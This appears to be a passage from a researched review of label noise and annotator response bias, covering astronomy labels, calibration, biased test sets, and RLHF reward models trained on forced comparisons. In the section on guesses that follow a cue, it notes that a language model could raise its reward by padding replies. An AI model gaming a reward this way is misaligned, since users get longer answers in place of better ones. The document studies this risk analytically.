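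*Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) shows that when error rates depend on the item, no method can learn reliably from noisy labels without some clean labels or strong assumptions about the data. In the worst case, the remaining error is proportional to the average noise rate, however many labels the developer collects.

### Radio galaxies

A study of expert labels in astronomy describes a default of this kind. Radio galaxies shoot out jets that glow at radio wavelengths, and astronomers sort them by shape. In FRI galaxies, the glow is brightest near the center and fades outward. FRII galaxies have bright spots toward their outer ends. A few hybrids look like FRI on one side and FRII on the other.

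Walls, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification*, wanted a model to estimate its uncertainty about these classes, so they needed labels that captured the experts' own doubts. They used MiraBest, a set of 1,256 images that other astronomers had already labeled and marked as confident (852) or uncertain (404). Eight of the 14 radio astronomers they invited to label the images again supplied 4,641 labels. With the original labels counted as one more annotator, each image had 4.7 labels on average.

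The annotators could choose FRI, FRII or hybrid, but had no option for "too blurred to tell". Many of the images were blurred, and several annotators told the researchers that they chose FRII in such cases.

The annotators had reasons to default to FRII when they were unsure. At the greatest distances, telescopes detect only the most luminous galaxies, which are more often FRII. A small source with two bright spots also looks more like an FRII when no faint tails are visible. The default was therefore probably right more often than a coin toss, but the FRII label was the same whether the annotator had seen the bright spots or inferred them.

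As a result, faint and noisy images often had unanimous labels even though everyone was uncertain. Walls and colleagues measured disagreement by entropy, which is zero when all the labels match. Entropy averaged 0.25 for images that the majority labeled FRII and 0.40 for those it labeled FRI. The researchers think the default probably also inflated the number of FRII labels, but they could not check because nobody knows the true classes.

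They then took a model that other researchers had pre-trained on about 100,000 unlabeled radio images and fine-tuned it on the majority labels. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same pre-trained model on the original labels.

| Labels used for fine-tuning | Accuracy on confident images | Accuracy on uncertain images |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 92% | 76% |
| Original MiraBest labels | 98% | 91% |

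The labels also affected how the model grouped the images internally. Training on the majority labels produced a tight cluster of FRI galaxies and a scattered group of FRIIs, while training on the original labels produced the reverse. Walls and colleagues explain that annotators gave the FRI label only to the clearest cases, so the FRII label covered a mixture of real FRIIs and images too unclear to interpret.

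The difference in accuracy is weaker evidence of harm than it looks, because the model trained on majority labels had less training data. The researchers set aside an eighth of the images for calibration when training that model, but not when training the other. They doubt that having less data explains the change in the clusters, since earlier work with the same architecture achieved comparable accuracy with a much smaller training set.

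A more serious problem is that they do not state which labels they scored each model against. If they tested each model on the kind of labels it had learned from, the second model only had to imitate one team of astronomers, while the first had to predict the majority among a changing group of people. One team's labels may be easier to imitate even if they are no more correct. The numbers are also small. An eighth of the dataset is 157 images, of which about 50 would be uncertain, so the gap between 76% and 91% amounts to seven or eight galaxies. The strongest evidence in the study is the annotators' account of their default, and the reversed clusters are consistent with it.

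The default also distorted the model's uncertainty estimates. Walls and colleagues used conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of possible classes meant to include the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 87% of the time. The size of the sets depends on how much probability the model gives to the right answers on the calibration images. Because these images had no certain answers, the researchers drew 100 labels for each image at random from those its annotators had given.

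This works only if the annotators' labels reflect their doubt. When an unreadable image has five FRII labels, all 100 draws are FRII, and the method treats the image as easy. The sets it returns will then be too small and will probably miss the correct class more often than intended. The sets were also unstable. At a target of 84%, nearly every set contained a single class, but at 85% a large share contained two or three. The researchers attribute this jump partly to the default, which gave the ambiguous images nearly identical scores, and partly to the small dataset.

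### Memorized errors and learned errors

Large neural networks can memorize their training labels, including the wrong ones, but a model that does this can still predict well on new items. Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, simulated a task in which labels were wrong at a rate of 10% or 20%, depending on the item, and trained five kinds of model on 4,096 examples. All five fit the noisy labels almost perfectly. On new items, a single decision tree's error rate was 13.1 percentage points higher than that of the best possible classifier, while the error rate of a random forest, which combines many trees, was only 0.5 points higher. The forest had also memorized the wrong labels, but they had little effect on its predictions for other items.

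That protection relies on correct labels outnumbering wrong ones among similar items, and a default can reverse that balance where items are unclear. Nikolaou also proposes choosing between models by how little their predictions change from one training sample to another. This can fail when the two error rates differ, because a model that has learned a default will give the same wrong answers whichever sample it was trained on. In that case, Nikolaou recommends correcting for the noise when validating the models.

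Lim, Larson and Leach (2024), in *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise*, looked at whether networks memorize human errors or learn them from similar examples. Their measure of memorization compares two probabilities:

P(model gives the recorded label, if trained on the item) − P(model gives it, if not trained on the item)

A high value means that the model reproduces the label only because it has seen that item. When both probabilities are high, the model would have made the same mistake without seeing the item, because it learned it from other items.

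The researchers used labels that 747 crowdworkers had given to 50,000 CIFAR photographs. Between 17% and 18% of the labels were wrong. The researchers also generated artificial errors that confused each pair of classes at the same rates as the workers had, but on randomly chosen images. They trained 1,500 networks for each set of labels, leaving out a random 30% of those labels each time. The networks learned more of the human errors than of the artificial ones without memorizing them, and they failed to learn many of the artificial errors at all.

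The learned errors came in clusters of similar pictures. One group of deer, some of which may have been moose, was labeled "horse", and some airplanes were labeled "ship" or "bird". Lim and colleagues cite an earlier result that networks trained on the human labels were up to 6% less accurate than networks trained on artificial errors with the same confusion rates. Most of the workers' mistakes were probably honest confusions rather than default answers. But a default answer for unclear images would also give similar pictures the same wrong label, so networks would probably learn it just as easily.

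### Confidence that no longer matches accuracy

A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the comments it rates as 80% likely to be attacks should be attacks. The formula for the learned probability implies that noisy labels distort calibration even when training goes perfectly. With even guessing at a = b = 0.1, the model gives a 90% probability of attack to comments that are certainly attacks and 10% to comments that are certainly harmless, so its probabilities are too close to 50%. With a default to B at a = 0.2, it gives certainly harmless comments a 20% probability and overstates the chance of an attack for every comment that isn't certain to be one.

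Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, tested how wrong labels affect a model that answers multiple-choice questions about short messages, such as which department should handle a support ticket. A language model wrote the 2,818 training messages and their labels, and the researchers replaced some of the labels with wrong ones. With clean labels, the trained model's average confidence was 6.6 percentage points higher than its accuracy. With 20% of the labels wrong at random, its confidence was 12.3 points lower than its accuracy, and with 40% wrong, it was 24.3 points lower.

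At 10% random noise, the usual summary of calibration error hardly changed (6.4% against 7.0%), because overconfidence had turned into underconfidence of about the same size. Each noisy result comes from a single training run, but the shift was in the same direction every time.

Some of this shift may come from the last step of training, in which developers adjust a model's confidence using held-back labels. Khan and Misri's held-back labels contained the same errors as the rest. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) found that with 20% noise in both the training and the validation labels, a network lost only a little accuracy, but adjusting its confidence made its calibration considerably worse.

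Many systems pass an item to a person when the model's confidence is low. A model trained on unanimous FRII labels may assign high confidence to the images that the experts could not read, in which case the system would not pass them to a person.

### Test sets with the same bias

Test labels usually share the bias of the training labels. A test set might repeat the earlier example, with 250 sarcastic comments among 1,000 and 100 harmless ones labeled as attacks. The table compares the model that labels all sarcasm as an attack with one that is always right.

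| | True accuracy | Accuracy on the biased test set |
|---|---|---|
| Model that calls all sarcasm an attack | 87.5% | 97.5% |
| Model that is always right | 100% | 90% |

A developer who trusted the test would pick the worse model. Symmetric errors would not have this effect. If 10% of test labels were wrong at random, a model with true error rate e would have a measured error rate of 0.1 + 0.8e on average. Every model's score would be off, but the better model would still tend to score higher. Diochnos explains that symmetric noise allows learning because it preserves the expected order of the candidate models.

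In 2021, Northcutt and colleagues reported widespread label errors in standard test sets. Such errors can make model rankings unstable, as *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) notes.

Such errors can cancel out in a model's score. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined 103 models on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, using test images chosen because models often fail on them. On images with re-checked labels, the best model's accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%. Yet 26% of its apparent errors were correct, while 13% of its apparent successes matched a wrong label, naming something that was not in the picture. With so many classes, a model would rarely match a wrong label by luck, so it had probably learned some of the same confusions from its training data.

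Such errors may be more common in tests derived from ImageNet. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) estimates that these tests have 1.7 to 5.8 times ImageNet's error rate.

The effect on rankings varies. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, the models' order changed much less than their scores. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) studied systems that turn questions into database queries and found only a weak correlation between their rankings before and after correction.

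Test labels from a separate group of annotators can reveal a bias in the training labels. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* relabeled training data for deciding which meaning a word has in a sentence, and changed 21% of the labels. Systems trained on the new labels scored higher on tests that other people had labeled earlier. If the test labels had come from the old training set, many of the corrections might have counted as errors. A separate test set can still miss a bias that both groups of annotators share. It can also miss one caused by a task layout that both groups used, since the choice of layout alone changed models' scores in the experiment with hateful tweets.

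### Can large models tolerate noisy labels?

There is good evidence that neural networks can learn from extremely noisy data. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues added 100 randomly labeled copies of handwritten digits for every correctly labeled one, and a network still recognized over 90% of new digits. Biasing the wrong labels toward particular classes made little difference, as long as the correct label remained the most common by a small margin. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves a related result for symmetric noise, where a mislabeled example is equally likely to get any of the wrong labels. With unlimited data, certain networks reach the best possible accuracy if fewer than (K − 1)/K of the labels are wrong, where K is the number of classes. That limit is 50% with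 two classes and 90% with ten.

*Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) shows that the limit for class-dependent noise is lower when the errors are spread over fewer wrong classes. If all of a class's errors go to one other class, the correct label stops being the most common once 50% of its labels are wrong, however many classes there are.

These results concern noise that is symmetric or depends only on the class. Rolnick and colleagues let the wrong label depend on which digit an image showed, but not on how legible it was. They also kept all the correct labels and added wrong ones, whereas an annotator's default replaces correct labels. If annotators default to one label on unclear items, the correct label can keep a large majority across the whole class but be in the minority among the unclear items, and a model will learn the default for those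 items. Chew and colleagues point out that methods for handling noise often assume random or class-dependent errors because researchers still know little about how real errors arise.

Even class-dependent noise can harm accuracy when data are limited. Khan and Misri found that a neural network lost no detectable accuracy with 10% random errors and 3.4 percentage points with 20%. It lost 7.4 points when the 20% of wrong labels were always the answer most easily confused with the correct one, even though the correct label was still four times as common as the wrong one. The researchers chose the confusable answers by looking at their models' mistakes on the test items, which may exaggerate the difference. They also can't tell whether the harm came from concentrating the errors on one answer or from choosing a confusable one. A much simpler classifier based on short sequences of words and characters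 lost more accuracy in both cases, 6.9 points with random errors and 10.1 with confusable ones.

More recent claims that models tolerate wrong labels concern language models trained by reinforcement learning. The model writes a solution to a problem and receives a reward if its answer matches a stored one. Earlier researchers had reported that models trained only on wrong stored answers did almost as well as models trained on correct ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-checked the supposedly wrong answers from one such study and removed 16.4% of them, mostly because they were correct. Training on the rest gave 9% lower accuracy on a standard mathematics test than training on correct answers, and was no better than rewarding the model merely for presenting its answer in the requested format.

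Zhu and Kang also measured how real human errors affect training. They took 600 examples from a dataset in which annotators had written database queries to answer questions, and found and corrected mistakes in 372 of them. They then trained five language models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on the original and on the corrected examples. Training on the originals lowered accuracy by 5.7% to 12.1%, so the errors hurt even very large models. A training method designed to compensate for noisy rewards gave no consistent improvement. Because these annotators wrote queries instead of choosing from a list, the figures measure the effect of human error in general and do not isolate response bias.

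## Forced comparisons in language model training

Software can check whether a language model has solved a mathematics problem correctly, but not whether an apology sounds sincere or travel advice is useful. To judge qualities like these, developers usually show an annotator two replies to the same message and ask which is better. If the annotator has to pick one, the recorded label is the same whether they strongly prefer that reply, slightly prefer it or have no preference.

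### From comparisons to a reward model

The standard way to train on such judgments, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three stages. First, annotators compare pairs of replies. Next, the developer trains a reward model, usually a language model altered to output a single number, to score the preferred reply in each pair higher. Finally, the language model being trained generates new replies, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model so that its replies score higher. Annotators see only the replies from the first stage, so the reward model has to extend their judgments to text that nobody has compared.

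The most common training objective, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons published in 1952. It gives each reply a reward r and assumes that

P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. A difference of 1 makes it 73%, and a difference of 2 makes it 88%. Nobody tells the reward model what the rewards should be. Training looks for rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the sum over all comparisons of

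−log P(annotator prefers the chosen reply to the rejected one)

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this formula as logistic regression on differences in reward. It also cautions that the formula is a convenient approximation and doesn't imply that human values come down to one number. Because only differences count, adding 10 to the reward of every reply would leave the probabilities unchanged. Comparisons can therefore show that one reply is better than another, but not that either is good.

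A popular alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses the language model itself as the reward model instead of training a separate one. A reply's implied reward rises with how much more likely the model is to write it than before this training. DPO fits the same Bradley-Terry formula to the same comparisons, so guessed answers distort it in much the same way.

### Coin flips shrink the reward

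Suppose that in a share L of comparisons the annotator can't tell which reply is better and picks one at random. If p is the true preference for reply A, the share of labels that favor A will be

(1 − L)p + L/2

This is the earlier formula for noisy labels, with both error rates equal to L/2. The table shows what a reward model would learn if 30% of the answers were chosen by coin flip.

| True difference in reward | True preference for A | Observed preference | Learned difference |
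|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 66% | 0.67 |
| 2 | 88% | 77% | 1.19 |
| 4 | 98% | 84% | 1.64 |

However good A is, 15% of the labels will favor B by chance, so the difference estimated from the labels can't exceed about 1.73. Large differences therefore shrink more than small ones, and the estimated differences no longer add up. If A's true reward is 2 higher than B's and B's is 2 higher than C's, adding the two estimated differences puts A 2.4 above C, while comparing A and C directly gives 1.6. No set of three rewards fits all of these labels, so the reward model can only fit them approximately.

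If annotators guess at the same rate on every comparison, the harm is limited, because the better reply still gets the higher reward. The guessing only shrinks the difference between the rewards. Developers usually balance the reward against a penalty for moving too far from the original model, so a smaller difference mainly keeps the trained model closer to the original.

Guessing does more damage when it affects one quality of the replies more than another. If annotators always recognized the better tone but had to guess about medical accuracy 80% of the time, as raters without medical training might under Google's rule against skipping, a true reward difference of 2 would be estimated as 0.3 in pairs that differ only in accuracy and still as 2 in pairs that differ only in tone. A language model trained on these estimates would receive a larger reward for a slight improvement in tone than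 for a large one in accuracy.

### Guesses that follow a cue

An annotator who doesn't know which reply is better may fall back on something easy to see, such as length. If p is now the true preference for the longer reply, and unsure annotators always choose the longer one, its share of the labels becomes

(1 − L)p + L

With L at 30%, the reward model would learn these differences in favor of the longer reply:

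| The longer reply is really | Coin flips when unsure | Longer reply when unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Better by 2 | +1.19 | +2.40 |
| Equally good | 0 | +0.62 |
| Worse by 2 | −1.19 | −0.48 |

Length now raises a reply's score by itself. Between two equally good replies, the longer one scores 0.62 higher, and a longer reply still scores higher if it is worse by less than 0.92. The language model can therefore increase its reward by writing longer replies, which is much easier than writing better ones. It may pad its answers even to questions on which the annotators had clear preferences.

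If the order of replies is random, a habit of choosing the one on the left adds random noise to the training data, because a reward model normally scores each reply without information about its position on the annotator's screen. But if one chatbot's replies always appear on the left, the habit rewards whatever is typical of that chatbot's writing. *DIAL* (2026), a study of automated judges, notes that the original display order in one comparison dataset, PandaLM, was one-sided.

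(Reward models can have position biases of another sort. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that the accuracy of every reward model it tested depended on where the correct option appeared in a list of answers. That order is part of the text, and annotators' habits need not have caused the bias.)

### Which cues people follow

Recent data suggest that a reply's position has little effect on people's choices overall. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyzed 137,113 votes from Compar:IA, a French site on which people compare chatbots' replies. The first chatbot won 49.94% of the contests that had a winner. If 30% of voters had been unsure and always chosen the first reply, it would have won about 65%. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), which also used a random order, people chose the second reply almost exactly half the time. Some people may still favor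 the first reply and others the second, which these averages wouldn't show, but those biases would cancel out in training too.

Appearance seems to matter more. In the French votes, bold text had a stronger link with winning than any other formatting feature. A reply with one standard deviation more bold text than the other reply had 19% higher odds of winning, after adjustment for which chatbots were being compared and for other formatting. That would raise a 50% chance of winning to 54%. The bold text was not assigned at random, though, and a chatbot may use more of it in answers that are also better organized.

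Human judges also tend to prefer longer responses. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which compared voice chatbots, measured a bias of +12.9% toward longer responses among human judges and a position bias of only −1.76. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of automated judges in several languages, people's preference for longer replies was strongest in Hindi, where they chose the longer reply as more relevant 85.6% of the time.

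A preference for longer replies is not necessarily a response bias, because a longer reply may contain more of what the user needed. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), researchers generated answers at several levels of quality, and the better answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons. They then reversed the difference in length and collected 300 new judgments of pairs from 12 annotators, but concluded that their analysis still could not separate length bias from substantive quality. Recording how sure annotators are would help separate the two. If annotators fall back on length when they can't decide, the preference for longer replies should be strongest in the comparisons they found hardest.

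### The same person, different ratings

Asking annotators twice is one way to find out whether they have a preference at all. Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets for people who had, in effect, been asked twice. In PRISM, people chatted with language models and scored the replies on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100 for harm. Both datasets contain ratings instead of forced choices, but developers can turn ratings into comparisons, and unstable ratings are a poor basis for those comparisons.

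The researchers found pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, using software that measures how close two texts are in meaning. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs with the same annotator | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (20%) | 240 (36%) |
| Median annotator's own rate of inconsistency | 56% | 37% |

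These rates probably overstate how often people contradicted themselves. The 56% for PRISM seems to come from a much larger pool, described in an appendix, in which 55% of 43,933 pairs were inconsistent. The rate in that pool was almost the same for identical prompts as for loosely similar ones, so most of the differences probably come from something other than the prompt, most likely the replies. PRISM's participants scored up to four models' replies to the same opening message and had good reason to score them differently. Even among the 136 inconsistent pairs, only 65 had both identical prompts and identical replies.

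The PluriHarms paired ratings come from only seven pairs of prompts. In four of these pairs, the researchers judged that the two prompts deserved different scores. In the other three, the two prompts made the same request in different words. Even for these three, 29% of people's paired ratings differed by more than 15 points, and 17% by more than 30.

In one of the three rewordings, both prompts asked how to find weaknesses in software. The two scores were more than 30 points apart for 22% of annotators, but the averages were 48.2 and 49.3 because the changes went in both directions. Averaging many people's ratings would therefore remove most of the instability in this question. It would not remove the shared effect of the wording in another pair of prompts, which asked for a way to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems. One person rated the first version 100 and the second 0, and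 the average across annotators also fell, from 79.6 to 64.7.

### Forty-four repeated ratings

The strictest test used cases in PRISM where the same person had rated the same reply, from the same model to the same prompt, more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases with scores at least 15 points apart and sorted them by probable cause.

| Probable cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
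| No real preference (non-attitude) | 25 | A standard reply to "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100 |
| Preference formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 |
| Measurement problem, such as careless reading | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's message, rated 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement with a political statement, rated 63 and 85 |

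It's hard to imagine what view of a greeting would justify all three scores. The proportions in the table are less certain. The researchers sorted the cases themselves and acknowledge that others might classify borderline ones differently. They classified a case as a non-attitude largely because its content gave no plausible basis for a preference, so all 18 routine exchanges, such as greetings and thanks, ended up in that category. That result reflects the definition more than the annotators. Because the researchers selected only inconsistent ratings, the 25 cases can't show how common non-attitudes are in PRISM as a whole.

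Some of the scores may also have changed because annotators compared each reply with the others on screen. A person may give a greeting a low score next to three warmer ones, and later give the same greeting a high score next to worse replies. Such ratings would be unreliable as absolute scores but could still reflect real preferences between the replies shown together.

### Verdicts that change without inconsistent annotators

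When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the more inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. The remaining annotators were stricter, with ratings that averaged 13.2 points higher than those of the people removed.

This analysis didn't use repeated ratings. The researchers grouped the prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm, and calculated for each person and theme

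inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / average variance of random sets of the same person's ratings

An inconsistency score near 1 means that an annotator's ratings vary as much within a theme as across prompts in general. But prompts in one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. An annotator can sensibly see no harm in asking where a bank's chief executive went to college and considerable harm in asking for schoolchildren's personal details. If both prompts count as privacy, rating them differently raises the annotator's score. Only about a ninth of the variation in these scores came from lasting differences between annotators, while half came from differences between themes. The score may therefore reflect how varied a theme's prompts are more than how reliable the annotator is.

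The researchers split the annotators at the median, so "inconsistent annotators" here also means half the group. To imitate a small annotation project, they repeatedly drew five people for each prompt and took a majority vote, counting a rating above 50 as harmful. Compared with drawing from all the annotators, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. Some verdicts near the cutoff would presumably change if a developer removed a random half, so the extra effect of removing inconsistent people is probably smaller than 18.6%.

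The 13-point gap is harder to dismiss because, if less consistent people are also more lenient, their errors won't cancel out, and a chatbot trained on their ratings would learn a more permissive standard. In signal detection terms, the two halves may differ in their criterion for calling something harmful as well as in their reliability. The gap doesn't establish which standard is right.

Ghafouri and colleagues discuss several objections, including that inattention explains the results. They reply that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and that they depend on wording and content. The second point is weak, since a hurried reader who reacts to alarming words would produce the same pattern. Another objection is that better statistical models could account for the noise. They answer that such a model would not distinguish a person with no preference from one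 whose preference depends on the wording, even though the first case calls for leaving the rating out and the second for improving the question.

The paper responds to the objection that errors average out in large datasets by arguing that systematic errors may not. It accepts that human feedback may become less important as developers rely more on rewards that software can check, but notes that safety training still depends on human feedback. It also acknowledges that nobody knows how common the problem is in the datasets companies use, or how much it affects the finished models. The study trained no reward models, and the paper leaves open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent ratings would improve one.

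### Ratings against choices

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 people label 720 pairs of replies from a widely used dataset released by the AI company Anthropic, with two people labeling each pair. Each person rated the replies one at a time on a five-point scale and, on another occasion, compared the same replies in pairs, with the option to answer "none".

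The choice implied by a person's two ratings matched that person's direct choice only 60% of the time. Two different people who compared the same pair agreed almost as often, at 59%. Most of the mismatches between a person's ratings and direct choice were mild. If "none" counts as compatible with either reply, people agreed with themselves 88% of the time and clearly reversed their preference in about one case in eight. Annotators also agreed with each other about as much on ratings as on comparisons, which casts doubt on the common belief that comparisons give more reliable data.

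The first reply in each pair won 43% of the comparisons and the second won 37%. The difference was probably not due to position bias, because the same annotators had given the first replies slightly higher ratings when they saw them separately. In the remaining 20% of comparisons, the annotators had no preference. Without a "none" option, they would have had to vote for one reply or the other.

### How often people call a tie

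Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the replies of two anonymous chatbots, lets users call a tie. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) examined 34 pairs of chatbots with at least 200 decisive votes each. The median tie rate was 11.4% overall and 21.1% among closely matched pairs, in which neither chatbot won more than 60% of the decisive votes. Only six pairs were that close, but across the whole sample the tie rate also tended to rise as the contest got closer, as one would expect if people use the option sensibly.

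In two datasets, people declined to pick a winner between two replies about 30% of the time. *DIAL* lists 7,738 votes from Chatbot Arena, of which 11% were ties and another 19% were for "both bad". In MT-Bench, which uses a fixed set of questions, 30% of human judgments were ties.

The harm from forcing annotators to choose depends on why they would have called a tie. If the replies are equally good, an even split of the votes is correct, and a reward model trained on enough labels will learn that the difference is zero. But most pairs get only one label, which has to favor one reply, and this adds noise. If one reply is better but the annotator lacks the knowledge to see it, random choices hide a real difference. In both cases, a cue such as length can lead most annotators to favor the same reply.

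Suppose that of 100 annotators comparing two replies, 40 prefer A, 30 prefer B and 30 can't choose. The longer reply is A.

| What happens to the 30 undecided answers | Share for A | Learned difference |
|---|---|---|
| The developer drops them | 57% | 0.29 |
| Each counts as half a win for both replies | 55% | 0.20 |
| The annotators must choose, and flip coins | 55% on average | 0.20 on average |
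| The annotators must choose, and take the longer reply | 70% | 0.85 |

Dropping ties makes the difference between two options look somewhat larger, because it removes the votes of people who saw none. Lee measured this effect on Chatbot Arena. For comparisons near the hard end of the range, counting ties as half wins reduced the winner's lead over 50% from 13.3 points to 10.5. Detecting the smaller lead reliably would take about 1.6 times as many votes. Forcing people to choose is not much worse than counting ties as half wins if those who see no difference guess at random. It is much worse if they rely on the same cue. The finished dataset does not show which votes were guesses.

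### Does training need the close pairs?

Some research suggests that a developer loses little by leaving out near-ties. *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to score replies from 0 to 9, grouped pairs of replies into three sets by the gap between their scores, and trained the same chatbot on each set using DPO. Pairs with a gap of 2 or 3 gave the best average result across six benchmarks. Close pairs, with a gap of 1, were 1.3 points worse, and very easy pairs, with a gap of 4 or more, were 5.4 points worse. Since the labels came from a language model, the result may not carry over to human annotators, who would probably guess more often on close pairs.

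Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, give a theoretical reason to want clear preferences. They measure the reward lost when a system picks the reply that its imperfect reward model scores highest. If the reward model's squared error is E, then without any assumption about how clear people's preferences are, the loss is at most proportional to

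E^(1/3)

When the best reply almost always wins by a clear margin, the bound approaches E. For an error of 0.001, the bound is then about 0.001 instead of 0.1, ignoring constants. A reward model can be slightly wrong and still choose the right reply if the runner-up is far behind.

Deleting unclear comparisons won't necessarily achieve the same gain. The theorem's condition is about how people compare the best reply with the alternatives for the prompts the system will face. Removing the hard cases from the training data doesn't make those prompts any easier to judge, and it leaves the reward model with less information about them.

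### Training methods that represent ties

A developer who keeps the ties needs a model with three outcomes. Statisticians proposed extensions of Bradley-Terry for this purpose decades ago, and Luo and colleagues cite two: the Rao-Kupper model of 1967 and the Davidson model of 1970. In the Rao-Kupper version,

P(annotator prefers A) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + k × e^r(B))

The probability of preferring B has the same form with A and B exchanged, and the remaining probability is that of a tie. If k is 1, ties never happen and the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. A larger k makes ties more common.

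*Reward Lightning* (2026) trains a reward model for generated video using a Bradley-Terry model with ties, with k set to 5. Under the formula above, two equally good videos then have a 67% chance of a tie, which falls to 38% if one video's reward is 2 higher. Training on a tie therefore pushes the two rewards together, while training on a decisive vote pushes them apart. According to the paper, the ordinary Bradley-Terry model often gives tied videos sizable differences in reward, as if people had clearly preferred one.

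Using a single value of k assumes that all annotators are equally ready to call a tie. They probably differ in this, as they do in how readily they call a comment an attack. The formula also treats every tie as evidence that the two items are equally good, which is wrong if the annotator simply couldn't judge them. A vote for "both bad" fits even less well, because it means that both replies deserve a low reward, and a model based only on differences can't lower both at once.

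Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, try to recover ties from data that records a winner for every comparison. Their version of DPO divides each comparison among three possibilities: the label is right, it is reversed, or the pair is effectively a tie. The weights depend on the language model's implied preference at that point in training. If this preference strongly agrees with the label, the method mostly trains on the label as recorded. If it strongly disagrees, the method mostly trains on the reversed label. If the preference is weak either way, the method gives more weight to keeping it small. Training starts with ordinary DPO because the model's early preferences are too unreliable to use for correcting labels.

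In one test, the researchers replaced up to 30% of the training pairs with pairs whose replies had identical quality scores, which made the preference labels on those pairs arbitrary. Without these ties, their model beat one trained by ordinary DPO on the same data in 58.3% of head-to-head comparisons. With 30% of the pairs replaced, its win rate rose to 68.5%.

The results on human ties are weaker. In MultiPref, a dataset with several human judgments per pair, the method gave the tie possibility an average weight of 0.081 when the annotators were unanimous and 0.100 when most had called a tie. This difference is in the right direction, but the method still gave the other two possibilities 90% of the weight on pairs that most annotators considered tied. In a separate test on ordinary training data, removing the tie component lowered the average win rate only from 59.0% to 57.6%, while removing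 the component for reversed labels lowered it to 51.6%.

The method also has trouble with errors that unsure annotators are likely to share. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that its corrections may be wrong if the language model itself makes systematic errors. If annotators usually chose the longer reply when they couldn't decide, the language model could learn to favor longer replies. It might then treat labels that correctly prefer shorter replies as mistakes and reverse them.

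## When a language model is the annotator

Language models now supply many of the labels that people used to. They produced all the labels in Khan and Misri's experiment and scored the replies that He and colleagues used to train a chatbot. A model doesn't get bored or need to earn a living, so it lacks most of the motives that lead people to answer carelessly. But if its labels depend on the order of the options, a model trained on those labels can learn that bias as easily as it would learn a person's.

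Experiments that put survey questions to language models only partly support the common assumption that models have the same biases as human respondents. Eckman and colleagues, in slides for their 2026 course, list three shared biases: acquiescence, a preference for the first option, and social desirability (favoring answers that look good to others).

### Survey experiments on models

In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) took opinion questions from a long-running American survey and altered them in ways known to shift people's answers. For example, a choice between "more united" and "more divided" became "Wouldn't you agree that the United States is more united now?" They collected 50 answers to each version from nine models, all variants of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. The study used 2,578 question pairs in total. For three of the changes, the table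 shows how many models shifted significantly and by how many percentage points.

| Change to the question | Pairs | Shifted as people do | Shifted the other way | No significant shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree wording | 176 | 6 models (2 to 19 points) | 1 model (12 points) | 2 models |
| Options in reverse order | 271 | 3 models (5 to 46 points) | 4 models (9 to 11 points) | 2 models |
| "Don't know" added | 126 | 5 models (2 to 4 points) | 1 model (12 points) | 3 models |

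The three models whose answers shifted as people's do when the options are reversed had received no training to follow instructions, while the four that shifted the other way had all received some. The "don't know" test measured only whether a model chose the middle option less often, so it can't show how readily a model responds "don't know" when it has no answer.

Even the shifts in the human direction are weak evidence of a human-like bias, because the models also reacted to changes that don't affect people. Wording questions to ask for agreement made GPT-3.5 Turbo choose the suggested answer 5.5 points more often, but scrambling the letters inside words made it choose the first answer 28.7 points less often. In people, wording matters most to those unsure of their opinion, but Tjuatja and colleagues found no link between uncertainty and sensitivity to wording in seven of the nine models.

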